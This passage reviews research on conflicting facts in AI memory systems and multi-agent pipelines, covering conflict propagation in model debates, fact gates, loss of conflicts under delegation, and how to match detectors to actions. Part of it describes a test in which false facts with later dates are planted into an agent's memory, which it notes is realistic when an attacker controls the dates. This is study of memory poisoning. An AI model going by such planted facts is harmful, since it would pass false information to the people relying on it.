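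Word overlap carries a similar risk. The memory system of Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, merges two values if their token F1, the harmonic mean of the shares of words that each has in common with the other, is at least 0.5. This rule would merge "open on Sundays" and "closed on Sundays", which share two of three words and so have a token F1 of 0.67. The system mostly compares names and other short values, and the researchers did not test what the rule removes.

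### Passing the conflict on

In their main experiment, Khan and colleagues test what a memory should do once it has found a conflict. The memory stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, along with who wrote it and when. Two facts conflict if they have the same subject and relation but different objects, and the relation normally has only one value, as date of birth does. This rule can't detect the contradiction in the train example, because departure time, duration and arrival time are three different relations.

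The memory held ten long conversations from the LoCoMo dataset. For 122 of 603 questions, the researchers could plant a false fact that contradicted the right answer, dated 30 days later and attributed to a different writer. Three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then debated each question for two rounds, and a judge gave the final answer. The debates had two versions, which differed only in what the memory passed on. In one, it passed on only the fact it ranked first. In the other, it passed on all the conflicting facts in ranked order, with their sources.

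In the first run, passing on the whole conflict slightly improved the final answers to 51 questions with planted conflicts, raising their token F1 against the correct answers by 0.084. The researchers then noticed that the memory considered at most 40 facts per question, chosen by trust and by distance from the question's subject in the store, not by relevance. It had retrieved only 12 of the 51 planted conflicts. With a limit of 200 facts, it found 40 of the 51.

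| Result with a limit of 200 facts, 122 questions | Top-ranked fact only | Whole conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.116 | 0.456 |
| Questions on which the planted fact succeeded | 22 | 7 |
| Tokens per question | 11,318 | 11,550 |

The gain of 0.340 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.267 to 0.414. It was measured on more questions than the first gain, so the two aren't strictly comparable. But the retrieval counts explain why the first gain was so small, because both versions of the debate had received the same text on the other questions.

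The choice of false facts favours passing on the whole conflict. The memory ranks still-valid facts first by date, and the planted facts always had later dates, so keeping only the top-ranked fact tends to discard the true one. This is realistic if an attacker can choose the dates, but the gain might be smaller with a better ranking or with ordinary mistakes. On HotpotQA documents, the gain was 0.111 on questions where the memory had retrieved a conflict, and not clearly different from zero over all questions. Every result comes from one model, and the method only covers facts that fit the memory's simple format.

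The same experiment tested a gate that could reject new facts or retire old ones. The gate scored a fact higher if the people and things it mentioned were already in the memory. The planted false facts reused names from the memory, but only 53% of the correct answers were already there, so false facts scored higher than true ones that introduced new people or things. With 200 facts in reach, the gate rejected three new facts, retired 123 old ones and lowered the F1 by 0.075. Models in a debate can't recover a true claim that the memory doesn't supply, although they can still reject a false one they have read.

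### Conflicts that disappear between agents

When several agents divide up the reading, a conflict can disappear without a deliberate choice to resolve it. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 numerical conflicts in the documents of 11 legal review tasks by changing a figure in some files but not others. The agents had to write a report of warning signs, and their instructions did not mention the conflicts.

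The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, one agent read everything. In the second, a lead agent could delegate to worker agents. In the third, the workers had to do all the reading, and the lead saw only their reports. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that were still present at each stage, pooled over two runs each of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, at similar cost.

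| Stage | One agent | Optional delegation | Required delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Both figures reached the lead | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Final report contained both | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Final report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Required delegation found the most conflicting figures but flagged the fewest conflicts. Most of the loss occurred when workers summarised their reading, since their summaries included both figures for only 35.2% of the pairs they had collectively read. A worker that has seen only one of two figures has no reason to single it out. Required delegation flagged 34.2% of the conflicts when one worker had read both figures, compared with 22.5% for the single agent on the same cases. When different workers had read them, it flagged only 10.0%, compared with the single agent's 18.9%.

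These two groups formed through the agents' own choices, so they may also differ in how hard the conflicts were to notice. Required delegation also combined three changes: workers were compulsory, the documents were in separate sets, and the lead could not read them. The workers' contributions do not easily explain the advantage of optional delegation, because with both GPT models the workers reported both figures of a pair in only one of 146 cases. A later check found three reports that the grading model had wrongly credited with flagging a planted conflict.

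Even the single agent flagged only about a third as many conflicts as it had read. Having both claims in its context was therefore not enough, and a separate detector might have helped at that point. When delegation was required, a detector that ran only on what the lead agent received could find at most 24.4% of the conflicts. Running it on the workers' notes before the workers summarise them would give it a better chance, though Zhang and colleagues did not test either detector.

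### Matching detectors to actions

The choice of detector should start from the decision that follows. The evidence for the pairings below varies.

| Action | What the detector has to establish | Suitable detector | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse a stored answer | Two questions mean the same | Entailment in both directions, or a judge | Inferred from tests of embeddings |
| Vote among samples | Which answers are the same | Exact match for short answers, entailment for longer ones | Tested for grouping answers |
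| Abstain | The answer is probably wrong | Error probe or semantic entropy | Tested for predicting errors |
| Search | A search would improve the answer | Token entropy as a cheap substitute | Tested on one 8-billion-parameter model |
| Alert a person | Two claims cannot both be true | A sensitive filter followed by a judge | Inferred from separate tests |

The worst mistake a system that reuses stored answers can make is to treat different questions as the same. If it has stored "Yes" for "Is the bridge open on Sundays?", reusing that answer for "Is the bridge closed on Sundays?" would be wrong. Missing a match only means calling the model again, so the threshold for a match should be strict, and a high cosine similarity is not enough.

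Voting can fail when a program groups answers too strictly or too loosely. Suppose three samples give 1932 as the year a bridge opened, three give May 1932 and four give 1923. A program that groups answers only if each entails the other counts three separate answers, so 1923 wins with four votes, although six samples support 1932. A looser rule based on embeddings might merge all ten. Reducing each answer to the detail the question asks for, here the year, avoids both errors.

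A system that abstains needs to predict its mistakes. It can withhold an answer when its samples conflict, and an error probe may also catch some errors that are repeated across samples. But Yuan and colleagues found that such a probe is a poor way to choose among several attempts at one problem.

People have limited time to read alerts and may start to ignore them if most are false. In the example of 1,000 pairs, a judge could read the 135 flagged pairs before a person does. If it confirmed 90% of the real contradictions among them and wrongly confirmed 5% of the other pairs, the person would receive about 41 alerts, 36 of them correct. These rates are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the judge isn't misled by the same pairs as the first detector. The judge also can't recover the ten contradictions that the first detector missed, so the first threshold should be low enough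 to let more doubtful pairs through.
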